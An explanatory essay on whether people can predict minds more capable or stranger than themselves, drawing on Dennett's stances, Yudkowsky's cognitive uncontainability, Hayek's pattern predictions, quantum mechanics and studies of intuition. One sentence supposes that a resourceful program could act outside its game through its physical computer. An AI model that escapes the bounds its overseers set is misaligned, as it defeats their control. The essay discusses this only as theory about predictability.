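# Can humans reason about and predict minds whose behaviour exceeds human intuition?

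## What it means for a mind to exceed human intuition

People predict other minds all day, mostly without noticing or consciously reasoning. A driver expects another driver at the junction to wait, and a shopkeeper expects the customer holding a coat to ask its price. This intuition works well for other people and tolerably well for dogs and horses, but less well for animals whose senses differ greatly from human ones and for machines that play chess better than any human. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked how well it would work for artificial or extraterrestrial intelligences that surpassed people at nearly everything.

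Physicists use calculation to predict phenomena that nobody can picture, which has led some to hope that careful theory could do the same for minds. Others think that capable minds are a special case because of what writers on artificial intelligence call Vinge's Principle: one usually cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do, since anyone who could would be as capable as that agent. Judging between these views requires defining "intuition", "understanding" and "unpredictable", since each has several meanings and the argument changes with the meaning.

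### Intuition and formal reasoning

An intuition here is a quick judgement that a person reaches without conscious steps, from inborn expectations or long practice. Formal reasoning means deriving conclusions by explicit rules, as in mathematics or logic, whether or not anyone can picture the result.

In a well-known puzzle, intuition and deliberate reasoning give different answers. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00 and the pair costs 2*b* + 1.00. Setting that sum equal to 1.10 gives *b* = 0.05, so the ball costs five cents. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that about half of the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and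 Harvard get this wrong, as do about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones. All these students can do the algebra, but many never check their first answer because it doesn't feel wrong.

Fast, intuitive judgements can be very good. Klein spent much of his career studying experts who make them, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse and nurses who spot an infection in a newborn before the blood test shows it. He and Kahneman explain such feats as recognition. A chess master has stored some 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and sees a promising move much as a child sees that an animal is a dog. For this to work, the surroundings must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them. Someone who meets a new kind of mind has had no such chance, so their intuitions about it come from somewhere else, usually from experience of people, and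 may feel just as convincing.

Philosophers disagree about what an intuition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) sets out accounts on which it is a belief, a disposition to believe, or a separate state in which something seems true. The entry restricts the term to the kind of intuition philosophers appeal to, which excludes the nurse and the fire commander covered by the broader definition above. Whichever account is right, an intuition can persist after a person has concluded that it is false. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line looks longer than the other even to someone who has measured both and believes they are equal. Similarly, someone who has solved a paradox often still feels drawn to the premise they rejected. The claim that a mind exceeds human intuition therefore means only that people's quick judgements about it go wrong and may keep going wrong.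 People might still be able to work out the truth by other means.

### Three things to know about a mind

Someone who says they do not understand bats might mean that they cannot tell what a bat will do next, or that they do not know how a bat's brain turns echoes into a flight path. Or they might mean that they do not know what being a bat is like for the bat, a problem that *What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974) made famous.

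Nagel, an American philosopher, chose bats as his example because few people doubt that mammals have experiences, and because most bats perceive by sonar, which resembles no human sense. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic, but this shows only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Nagel saw no comparable obstacle to learning how a bat's nervous system works. He suggested that intelligent Martians might come to know more about the human brain than humans ever will, yet still be unable to grasp what a rainbow looks like to a person. He also doubted that having experience implies anything about behaviour. If he is right, not knowing what a bat's experience is like need not limit how well we predict what it does. But it does make it hard to predict a bat by imagining ourselves in its place, a convenient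 method that people often use with each other.

A chess program shows the separation more cleanly, because its makers can know everything about how it works. In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett used one to distinguish three ways of predicting a system. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, called them stances:

- From the physical stance, one traces the currents through the circuits by the laws of nature.
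- From the design stance, one follows the instructions of the program and assumes that each part does its job.
- From the intentional stance, one assumes that the system acts rationally on beliefs and desires, and asks what the best move would be for a player with that information and those goals.

The physical and design stances would both work in principle, but Dennett thought them hopeless in practice for the best chess computers of his day, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent who has never seen the code can predict such a computer's moves better by looking for the strongest move and expecting the computer to play it.

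Those programs were weak, and good human players beat them regularly. Their designers had trouble predicting their moves because the programs were complex, not because they were cleverer than the designers. Dennett also conceded that the opponent's method is precarious. It fails if the machine's goals or information are unclear, if several moves are equally good, if the design has flaws, or if the opponent is worse than the computer at finding the best move. The last condition, which hardly mattered in 1971, matters a great deal against a program that no human can beat.

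The designer and the opponent learn nothing from this about what it is like to be the program, or whether it is like anything at all, but Dennett's point was that the opponent doesn't need to know this to predict the next move. The prediction is the same whether the opponent speaks of the machine's beliefs or of its stored information. Dennett seems plainly right about predicting moves, though many philosophers have thought that he passes too quickly over consciousness.

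### Strange minds and capable minds

Bats and chess programs are both hard to understand intuitively, but for different reasons. Bats puzzle us because their senses and way of life have so little in common with ours, though nobody thinks they are cleverer than people. A modern chess program plays better than any person at a game whose rules, pieces and aim people know thoroughly. Its play is hard to understand because people cannot see far enough ahead.

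An observer can hope to get better at predicting a mind that is merely strange by watching it, recording what it does and learning what it senses. With a more capable mind, further observation may reveal its aims and habits but still leave the observer unable to work out what move it will make.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) provides a term for both cases. An agent is cognitively uncontainable to an observer who cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable also depends on the domain. A novice playing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

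A mind usually exceeds human intuition because it is more capable than people, but Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of advanced artificial intelligence, describes another possible cause. A system might produce strategies nobody foresaw because it searches a part of the space of possibilities that people handle badly, even if it is less competent overall than the people it surprises. He suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this pattern. Surprise alone is therefore no evidence that a machine is smarter than its makers.

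Superior ability does not always make a mind uncontainable. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Players could fill the nine squares in 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and no one runs through them all. A few simple rules (block a line of two, take the centre when it is free) cover nearly everything that can happen. Holding an opponent's possibilities in mind should therefore include holding a rule that covers them, and in this sense people can contain a good deal through formal reasoning that they cannot contain through imagination. Yudkowsky cautions that the tic-tac-toe player is containable only so long as its options are in fact limited to the grid. A program runs on a physical computer, and a sufficiently resourceful one might have options that are not moves in the game.

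Some chess endings defeat human intuition almost completely, yet people can look up the correct play. Working backwards from checkmate, programmers have computed the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left and stored the results in tables. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes an ending of king, rook and knight against king and two knights in which White needs 262 accurate moves to force mate. Grandmasters understand these moves little better than beginners do. A lookup table is hardly a mind, but it helps clarify what it means to exceed human intuition. Its play is stronger than any human's and looks bizarre, but people completely understand how it works, and anyone with a copy can find out exactly what it will play.

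Yudkowsky also defines a stronger condition, strong uncontainability, in which an agent can use facts that observers lack to form plans they would not recognise as good even if they saw them. He imagines showing someone in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand cooling a house by running cool river water over its surfaces, but they would not understand the sketch, because they do not know the physics behind it. However, someone could in principle teach them that physics, and even without it they could notice that the room had become cooler. The example therefore does not help answer the harder question of whether some minds would remain beyond our understanding even after patient teaching.

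### Grades of prediction

That the eleventh-century observer can feel the cold without following the plan points to a further ambiguity. Consider some things one might predict about a game between a strong program and an amateur:

- It will play its bishop to the fifth rank on move 23.
- It will play one of three sensible-looking moves.
- It will not make an illegal move.
- It will win, with a probability of 99 percent.

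*Action prediction* means saying which particular move or step an agent will take next, and *outcome prediction* means saying what kind of state its actions will leave the world in. A person could be hopeless at predicting actions and still be almost always right about outcomes. Many kinds of prediction fall between the two, including predictions of what an agent will *not* do, which often matter most to people who have to live alongside it.

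Economists have long used this distinction. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Friedrich Hayek (1974) argued that the study of markets could mostly offer "pattern predictions", which describe the general features of what will happen but not the particular events. He gave the example of a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. To predict the result, an observer would need to know the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles from moment to moment. No observer can find all that out, but someone who knows the rules of various games will soon see which one is being played and what kinds of action to expect. Hayek regarded such predictions as second best, but he insisted that they count as science because events can prove them false.

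Hayek's spectator can foresee the kinds of play but not the score, whereas someone watching the chess program can be nearly certain of the result but not of the moves. The grades therefore can't be ranked on the assumption that broader predictions are always easier, and one has to specify what one is trying to predict.

One also has to say who is predicting, and with what. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds this into a formal definition. It takes some measure of how well a system does, such as whether a self-driving car arrives safely, and a family of predictors limited by a budget *b* of data, computing power or time. The unpredictability of the system is then the average error of the best predictor in that family:

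Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

In this formula, F_b is the family of predictors allowed by the budget, p̂ is the probability forecast that one of them makes, v is what actually happens, S is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets worse, and E is the average over cases. The same system can be predictable to one family and hard for another to predict. For example, an opponent with a copy of a deterministic chess program could run it to predict every move, while an equally skilled opponent without the copy could not.

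The paper illustrates the point with six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5 percent of journeys, so a passenger can't tell them apart by their average success rate. One car's success can be predicted well from how winding the road is, and another's from fog. Predicting the next two requires both features. The last two fail in patterns that neither feature explains, at least in a simple statistical model.

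Some error can remain however much thought goes into a forecast. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the best possible forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads. Under a common penalty, the squared difference between forecast and result, the average error of that forecast is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. A system that always succeeds or always fails has an unpredictability of zero, because forecasting the same result every time is never wrong. By this measure, a chess program that wins every game is perfectly predictable, even if nobody can name one of its moves in advance. This is partly a result of the definition, since the measure covers only how well the system does and not how it behaves along the way.

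Everyday speech blurs these distinctions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to feel that you can predict how an AI system behaves. One expected a system to become more predictable as they gained experience with it, which treats unpredictability as the observer's ignorance. Another questioned the point of a system that was too predictable. The sample is far too small to show how common each view is, but the answers show that people don't share one sense of "predictable". A claim that a mind is unpredictable is not very informative unless it specifies what can't be predicted, to what degree and by whom.

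### The question in its precise forms

The question whether humans can reason about minds that exceed their intuition is, first of all, a question about behaviour. Knowledge of how a mind works matters to it as one possible route to prediction. What it is like to be that mind matters only if it makes a difference to what the mind does. With that settled, the question divides into four:

- If a mind is strange but no more capable than people, can observation and formal reasoning supply the predictions that intuition gets wrong, and at what grade?
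- If a mind is more capable than its observers, can they predict its actions, the outcomes of its actions, or neither?
- Must the people who make a correct prediction find the theory behind it intelligible, or is it enough that the derivation works?
- Could there be a mind whose behaviour no human method would ever predict better than guesswork, at any grade worth having, however much time, computing power and teaching people had?

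## How physicists calculate what they cannot picture

Quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use for light and matter at the smallest scales, is the best evidence that people can predict what they cannot picture. Many of its predictions contradict common sense, yet experiments keep confirming them. A single photon, or particle of light, passing through a few mirrors is enough to show how the calculation works.

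### One photon and two paths

A beam splitter is a half-silvered mirror that lets half of a light beam through and reflects the rest. If a physicist sends photons at it one at a time, with a detector on each of the two outgoing paths, exactly one detector clicks per photon. Each detector clicks about half the time, in no discernible order. This naturally suggests a tiny ball that goes one way or the other at random.

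In a Mach-Zehnder interferometer, two ordinary mirrors steer the two paths back together to cross at a second beam splitter, with detectors D1 and D2 behind it. When a physicist has adjusted the paths properly, D1 clicks every time and D2 never does. If the photon were a ball, it could reach D1 by two routes, each with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so D1 would click half the time, and so would D2.

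Physicists get the right answer by giving each route an *amplitude*, a number that may be negative or may involve *i*, the square root of −1. Dhand, D'Souza and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding quantum physics through simple experiments*, set out the rules for university students with no background in physics. The ones that matter most here are these:

- Multiply the amplitude by 1/√2 whenever the photon passes through a beam splitter, and by *i*/√2 whenever it reflects off one.
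- If nothing could reveal, even in principle, which route the photon took to a detector, add the amplitudes of the routes.
- The probability of a click is the squared size of the total. For a number *x* + *yi*, that is *x*² + *y*².

Elitzur and Vaidman (1993), in *Quantum Mechanical Interaction-Free Measurements*, do the calculation for a photon that enters travelling to the right, with D1 to the right of the second splitter and D2 above it. They also multiply by *i* at each ordinary mirror, which doesn't change the probabilities because each route meets one such mirror.

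After the first splitter, the amplitude for moving right is 1/√2 and the amplitude for moving up is *i*/√2. The mirrors then swap the directions. The part that was moving right now moves up, with amplitude *i*/√2, and the part that was moving up now moves right, with amplitude *i* × *i*/√2 = −1/√2. At the second splitter each part can pass through or reflect, which gives two routes to each detector:

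| Detector | Part moving up | Part moving right | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | reflects: *i*/√2 × *i*/√2 = −1/2 | passes: −1/√2 × 1/√2 = −1/2 | −1 | 1 |
| D2 | passes: *i*/√2 × 1/√2 = *i*/2 | reflects: −1/√2 × *i*/√2 = −*i*/2 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of the two routes to D2 is open, a photon arrives there one time in four. When both are open, the amplitudes for the two routes cancel and no photon arrives.

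If an obstacle blocks the arm that the photon enters by reflecting at the first splitter, it stops the photon half the time, because the amplitude for that arm is *i*/√2, whose squared size is 1/2. Only the other arm then contributes at the second splitter, with amplitudes of −1/2 to D1 and *i*/2 to D2. Squaring their sizes gives a probability of 1/4 for each detector. Blocking one arm therefore lets photons reach D2, where none arrived before.

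Elitzur and Vaidman turned this into a way of testing bombs. In their thought experiment, some bombs have triggers so sensitive that a single photon sets them off, and others are duds whose triggers let photons straight through. A tester puts a bomb in one arm and sends in a photon. If D2 clicks, the bomb has not exploded but must be live, because D2 never clicks when both arms are clear. If D1 clicks, the tester learns nothing and tries again. The chance of identifying a live bomb without exploding it is therefore 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which comes to 1/3. No arrangement in classical physics could do this. Vaidman reports in *Are Interaction-free Measurements Interaction Free?* that physicists have since carried out several experiments on the principle, without bombs.

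Neither the ball picture nor the wave picture fits both experiments. The ball picture fits the experiment with one beam splitter, but it doesn't explain why D2 detects nothing in the interferometer. The wave picture does explain this, because waves cancel when the crests of one meet the troughs of another. But a wave that divided at a beam splitter should sometimes set off the detectors on both sides at once, and this never happens.

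Variations on the experiment are even harder to explain by picturing the photon as a ball. If an experimenter lengthens one arm by half a wavelength, every photon switches to the other detector, although only half the balls would have travelled through that arm. If a device records which path each photon takes without absorbing it, the detectors go back to clicking equally often, and lengthening an arm no longer has any effect. The rules cover this case too, because once a record of the path exists, physicists add the probabilities of the paths, 1/4 + 1/4, instead of their amplitudes.

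With both arms open, the rules predict which detector will click, but with one arm blocked they give only the odds. Standard quantum mechanics offers no better prediction for a single photon in that case.

### Bell's theorem

As Dhand and colleagues point out, a theory can reproduce all the single-photon results by supposing that each photon carries hidden instructions that settle in advance what it will do. That leaves a way to picture what a single photon does. But in 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that such theories face a difficulty when applied to pairs of particles.

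The usual version of his theorem carries the initials of Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published it in 1969. Two stations far apart each receive one particle of a pair. Each station chooses at random between two measurements, numbered 0 and 1, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose the particles carry fixed answers: A₀ and A₁ for the first station, B₀ and B₁ for the second. For each pair, consider

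S = A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

B₀ and B₁ are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. So S is 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Experimenters cannot make all four measurements on one pair, but by choosing measurements at random they can estimate the average of each product separately and combine the results.

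The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) explains that the same limit holds if the particles carry only probabilities instead of fixed answers. The proof assumes that what happens at one station depends on the measurement made there and on the pair's common origin, not on the choice made at the other station. It also assumes that the choices of measurement are independent of whatever the particles carry.

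Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value for certain pairs of electrons. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results. For an entangled pair, whose spins have a joint state but no separate states, the average product of the two results is minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Physicists can choose directions that are 135 degrees apart in the first three combinations in S and 45 degrees apart in the last. The first three averages are then about 0.707 and the last is about −0.707. Since S subtracts the last one, the total is 4 × 0.707, or 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

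The theorem doesn't rule out all hidden instructions. The physicists Louis de Broglie, in the 1920s, and David Bohm, in 1952, developed a theory with hidden variables that reproduces the quantum predictions. In it, the setting of one piece of apparatus affects the result at a distant one. Some kind of picture therefore remains possible, but not one in which each particle's results depend only on what it carries and what happens to it locally.

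Many experiments from the 1970s onwards found values above 2, but each left at least one of two gaps. Either the stations were close enough for a signal to pass between them during a measurement, or the detectors missed so many particles that the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both gaps at once in Delft, using electrons in two diamond chips 1,280 metres apart. Each station chose and finished its measurement in about 4.18 microseconds, less than the 4.27 microseconds light takes to cover that distance. Each station also produced a result every time, so every trial counted.

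Entangling electrons so far apart was the hard part. Each electron emitted a photon towards a third laboratory roughly midway between the stations, where a particular pattern of detections showed that the electrons were entangled. This worked about six times in a billion attempts. Before the test, the team calculated that their imperfect equipment should give S = 2.30 ± 0.07. They then collected 245 trials in 220 hours and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. Under any theory that obeyed Bell's conditions, the chance of so large a violation was at most 3.9 percent, even if the devices' behaviour depended on earlier trials.

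### The quarrel over pictures

In the 1920s the founders of quantum mechanics disagreed bitterly about whether a theory without pictures was good enough. Werner Heisenberg produced the first coherent version in 1925. He wanted it to deal only with observable quantities, such as those measured in the light atoms emit, and gave up trying to describe what goes on inside the atom. Max Born recognised Heisenberg's rules as those for matrices, arrays of numbers that few physicists then knew how to use. Position *q* and momentum *p* became matrices for which the order of multiplication matters: *qp* − *pq* = *i*ℏ, where ℏ is a constant of nature. This equation is hard to picture, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle*, the theory accounted for nearly all the spectroscopic data of the time.

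A year later Erwin Schrödinger offered a rival theory, in which an electron in an atom was a vibrating cloud of charge and the frequencies of its light came from resonance. He claimed that his theory had the advantage of being *anschaulich*, a German word that literally means "visualizable" but also means "intuitive" or "intelligible". Much of the quarrel was about which of these a theory had to be. *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads* suggests that, for Schrödinger, grasping a theory through some intuition of space and time was a key part of understanding it.

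Schrödinger called Heisenberg's matrix mechanics repulsively abstract. In a letter to the physicist Wilhelm Wien, quoted in *Chasing Individuation* (2016), he said he hoped the matrix method would disappear once his own theory had absorbed its results. Heisenberg wrote to Wolfgang Pauli in June 1926 that he found the physical part of Schrödinger's theory "disgusting" and that what Schrödinger wrote about its *Anschaulichkeit* was *Mist*, which translators have rendered as anything from "junk" to "bullshit". The two men disagreed openly at a colloquium in Munich the following month, according to *Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (2025).

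Yet Schrödinger himself had argued that the two theories were mathematically equivalent, and John von Neumann closed a gap in his argument in 1932. If they were equivalent, no experiment could distinguish them, and physicists could disagree only about how to interpret the mathematics and how easily people could use it.

Schrödinger had a strong case that his theory was easier to use. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (2018) argues that the loss of visualizability reduced, at least for a time, the range of problems that physicists could solve with quantum theory, and that wave mechanics suited most physicists' skills much better. But Schrödinger's wave could not be a cloud in ordinary space, as he had pictured it, because for two electrons it extends over six dimensions. Physicists kept his equation and came to read the wave as a source of probabilities. The theory they teach today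 combines his mathematics with Heisenberg's.

Heisenberg admitted in 1926 that matrix mechanics lacked the *Anschaulichkeit* that made its rival attractive. In 1927 he tried to supply it by redefining the word. Under his definition, people have an *anschaulich* understanding of a theory if they can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and see that it leads to no contradictions. He then imagined finding an electron's position with a microscope. Light of shorter wavelength locates the electron more precisely but disturbs its momentum more, so the more exactly one knows the position, the less exactly one knows the momentum. The product of the two uncertainties is roughly Planck's constant. A physicist could now estimate what the theory implied without multiplying matrices.

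### Is quantum mechanics intelligible?

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt draws on this quarrel in his account of scientific understanding. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) quotes his 2017 criterion. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation, in at least one of its representations. This is very close to Heisenberg's 1927 definition, and it requires no picture. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts the criterion because it is testable, since one can judge whether scientists have understood a new idea by what they can do with it.

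Quantum mechanics seems to meet the criterion for the interferometer. Once someone has learned that routes to a detector can cancel, they can predict without arithmetic that blocking an arm or recording the path will make the silent detector start clicking. Whether it meets the criterion for Bell's theorem is less clear. A physicist can learn to expect entangled pairs to exceed the limit of 2, but probably few would have expected this before Bell worked it out.

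Qualitative reasoning can also mislead the people who know the theory best. By changing the beam splitters, Elitzur and Vaidman found that they could identify almost half of the live bombs without an explosion. In a footnote, they wrongly argued that nobody could do better, relying on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs in some world. Another group devised a scheme that can in principle come as close to 100 percent as one likes. Vaidman later blamed the mistake on his own reasoning, not on the interpretation. He had overlooked the possibility of many worlds in which the bomb explodes at different times, each with a tiny probability.

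Quantum mechanics is therefore intelligible in de Regt's sense to trained physicists, at least for the kinds of case they know well, though it may still feel absurd to them. Dhand and colleagues say that physicists are baffled because they understand the ideas precisely enough to see how those ideas conflict with common sense, which is one way to read Richard Feynman's remark that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

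Matrix mechanics gave correct results in 1925, when most physicists found it opaque and its inventor did not claim that it was *anschaulich*. Correct predictions therefore came before the theory was intelligible in either sense, though the lack of intelligibility made it harder to use and meant that fewer people could use it.

### What made the success possible

Physicists could manage without pictures partly because their laws are compact. Dhand and colleagues need only seven rules for all their single-photon experiments, and anyone who doubts a step can check it by hand. Some calculations are still hard. Even the helium atom, with just two electrons, has no exact solution of the kind that hydrogen has, so Heisenberg had to approximate when he worked on it in 1926. The difficulty there is in working out what the laws imply, and no further laws are needed.

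Physicists can also repeat their experiments. Photons are interchangeable, as are electrons, and a laboratory can prepare thousands in the same state. Repetition is essential for testing a theory that often predicts only odds, because a single click is almost no evidence of whether the odds were right. The Delft result of 2015 came from 245 trials in one laboratory, with a 3.9 percent chance of a fluke, which was fairly weak evidence for giving up an intuition as deep as locality. Hensen, Kalb and colleagues therefore rebuilt the experiment and ran 300 more trials, reported in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016). They mixed some bits derived from Twitter messages into the random choices, and found S = 2.35 ± 0.18. On the strictest analysis the second run would not have been convincing alone, but treating both runs as a single test reduced the chance of a fluke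 to 0.8 percent. By then two other groups had closed the same gaps with photons.

Finally, physicists often caught each other's mistakes quickly. Niels Bohr saw Heisenberg's uncertainty paper only after it had gone to the publisher. He objected that a change in the electron's momentum would create no uncertainty if the change were known. The uncertainty arose because nobody could determine the change precisely in the same experiment. Heisenberg acknowledged the criticism in a note added in proof and gave an improved argument in his 1930 lectures. Elitzur and Vaidman's footnote was corrected within a few years.

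Some errors lasted much longer. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables. De Broglie had already proposed a hidden-variables theory, and Bohm revived it in 1952, so either the proof or the way people interpreted it had to be wrong. Bell's criticism of its assumptions did not appear until 1966. A plausible reason for the delay is that Bohm's theory and ordinary quantum mechanics predict the same experimental results, so experiments would not have exposed the mistake.

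## Whether training changes intuition or only overrules it

A physicist who has worked through the interferometer calculation often enough can tell at a glance which detector will register no photons. The picture of the photon as a little ball may still come to mind, and the physicist may only have become quick at suppressing it. Or practice may have built a new intuition that gives the right answer with nothing to suppress.

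If training only suppresses old intuitions, even experts on a strange mind should distrust their first impressions of it and keep returning to formal reasoning. But if training builds new intuitions, experts might eventually predict that mind as easily as they predict other people.

### Old intuitions under time pressure

Most of the evidence for suppression comes from asking people to judge statements quickly. The best-known experiment is Shtulman and Valcarcel's *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), which tested 150 college students on 200 statements, according to Scientific American. Half the statements had the same truth value under the naive theory that children form and the scientific theory they learn later, and the other half had opposite truth values.

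Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, an earlier report on 65 students, describe the design in detail. The statements covered ten domains and came in matched sets of four. For matter, one set was:

- "Rocks are composed of matter" (true in both theories)
- "Numbers are composed of matter" (false in both)
- "Fire is composed of matter" (true only in the naive theory)
- "Air is composed of matter" (true only in the scientific theory)

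If learning a scientific theory erased the naive one, the last two statements should have been no harder than the first two. In fact, the students were less accurate when the theories conflicted in all ten domains. They were also slower in all ten, clearly so in eight. The results for six of the domains were:

| Domain | Correct when theories agree | Correct when they conflict | Time when theories agree | Time when they conflict |
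|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 3.53 s | 4.13 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 3.25 s | 3.65 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 2.83 s | 3.35 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 3.46 s | 3.70 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.80 s | 3.97 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 4.00 s | 4.15 s |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so many of these students had probably never mastered evolution or mechanics. Their mistakes in those subjects may show only that they did not know the science. The delays are better evidence, because they mostly remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. A student who knew that coral is alive still took longer to say so than to say that fish are.

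Even the delays might only reflect familiarity. People might confirm "Ovens produce heat" faster than "Pressure produces heat" simply because it is a more familiar thought. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, reduced this problem by combining a few phrases, such as "has weight" and "needs nutrients", with many grammatical subjects. They also tried to remove the delay. In one experiment, 138 undergraduates judged statements about life and matter before and after a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics. The tutorial addressed the usual misconceptions directly, for instance by pointing out that algae are alive although they do not seem to move by themselves.

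On the topic they had studied, the students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81 to 92 percent, and the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The tutorial did not make them faster, since response times fell about as much on the topic they had studied (166 milliseconds) as on the other (178). This suggests that they had got used to the task. Shtulman and Young conclude that people acquire a scientific theory in addition to the intuitive one, and that teaching helps them choose between the two. But the tutorial lasted only seven minutes, so the study can hardly show what a career in science would do.

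Several psychologists have therefore tested professionals. Shtulman and Valcarcel describe work by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill in which Yale biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as alive than animals, though the difference was smaller than for undergraduates. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) examined the intuition that natural things exist for a purpose. Physical scientists reject such explanations when asked directly, but under time pressure they became more willing to accept statements such as "moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion".

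In a follow-up reported by The Psychologist, academics in the humanities also accepted more of these explanations when hurried. They accepted fewer than college students did, and no more than the scientists did. Long education of any kind seems to weaken the purpose intuition, and training in physics seems to have no further effect. But as Shtulman and Young point out, a string theorist may think about the origins of moss no more often than anyone else does. The experiment therefore shows that scientists keep some childhood intuitions, but these may not include the ones their own work contradicts every day. Timing quantum physicists on questions about interferometers would be a better test of that.

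Other evidence suggests that the old theory stays in place and the brain suppresses it. Brain scans show more activity in regions associated with detecting errors and inhibiting responses when people answer counterintuitive questions correctly. People with Alzheimer's disease, which weakens inhibition, often return to childhood answers. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* notes that patients define life by movement, even when they have plenty of time to respond. This would be hard to explain if education had erased the childhood theory.

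### New intuitions in geometry and mathematics

The suppression experiments mostly test whether an old intuition persists, so they leave open whether people can develop a new one alongside it. Four-dimensional space is a good test case because nobody has everyday experience of it.

It seems impossible to picture four directions at right angles to each other, but calculating a distance in four dimensions takes seconds with an easy extension of Pythagoras's theorem. If two points differ by *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* along the four directions, the distance between them is √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*² + *w*²). Two points that differ by 1 in every direction are therefore √4 = 2 apart. Someone who ignored the fourth direction would get √3, or about 1.73.

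In *Human four-dimensional spatial intuition in virtual reality*, Ambinder, Wang, Crowell and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers hyper-tetrahedra, the four-dimensional counterparts of triangular pyramids, and asked them to judge the distance between two corners or the angle between two edges. The researchers found that people with basic knowledge of geometry could learn to make these judgements by eye. *A case study on human learning of four dimensional objects* (2009) followed a single experienced observer, who could learn to judge distances by watching the shapes without handling them. Some of the displays showed one three-dimensional slice at a time, much as a hospital scanner shows a body in flat slices.

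In *Four-dimensional spatial reasoning in humans* (2008), volunteers practised moving through a four-dimensional computer-generated maze. They learned to travel to the end of a winding corridor and point accurately back to the start, which they could no longer see. One interpretation is that the brain navigates by general rules for spatial information, which practice can extend to new kinds of space, rather than by a built-in three-dimensional map.

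Neither experiment proves that anyone pictured a fourth dimension, because a volunteer might judge the visible part of a distance by eye and then adjust it by a rule of thumb. But if someone has practised a rule until it needs no thought, a judgement made with it would count as an intuition in the sense used here. The volunteers also had an easier task than the students judging whether air is matter, because they had no childhood theory of four-dimensional distances to contradict.

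Mathematicians do have earlier intuitions to contend with. In *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*, the mathematician Terence Tao divides a mathematical education into three stages. In the "pre-rigorous" stage, students learn from examples, pictures and loose arguments. In the "rigorous" stage, they redo the same subjects with precise definitions and proofs. In the "post-rigorous" stage, they return to intuition, now backed by the formal theory they have mastered. *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013) puts the ideal time for reaching the last stage at about the end of graduate study.

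A sum shows why the middle stage is needed. Most people assume that the order in which they add numbers makes no difference. The endless sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approaches about 0.693. Reordering the same terms so that two negative ones follow each positive one gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which approaches half as much, about 0.347. A student in the rigorous stage learns a theorem about when reordering leaves the sum unchanged. A mathematician in the post-rigorous stage will probably feel uneasy when someone reorders a sum like this, before recalling any theorem.

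Tao describes his own profession rather than an experiment, and his account does not show that the earlier intuition has disappeared. A mathematician with two seconds to answer might still say that order never matters. The two views are less opposed than they appear, because the old intuition can remain while a new one develops alongside it and usually overrides it.

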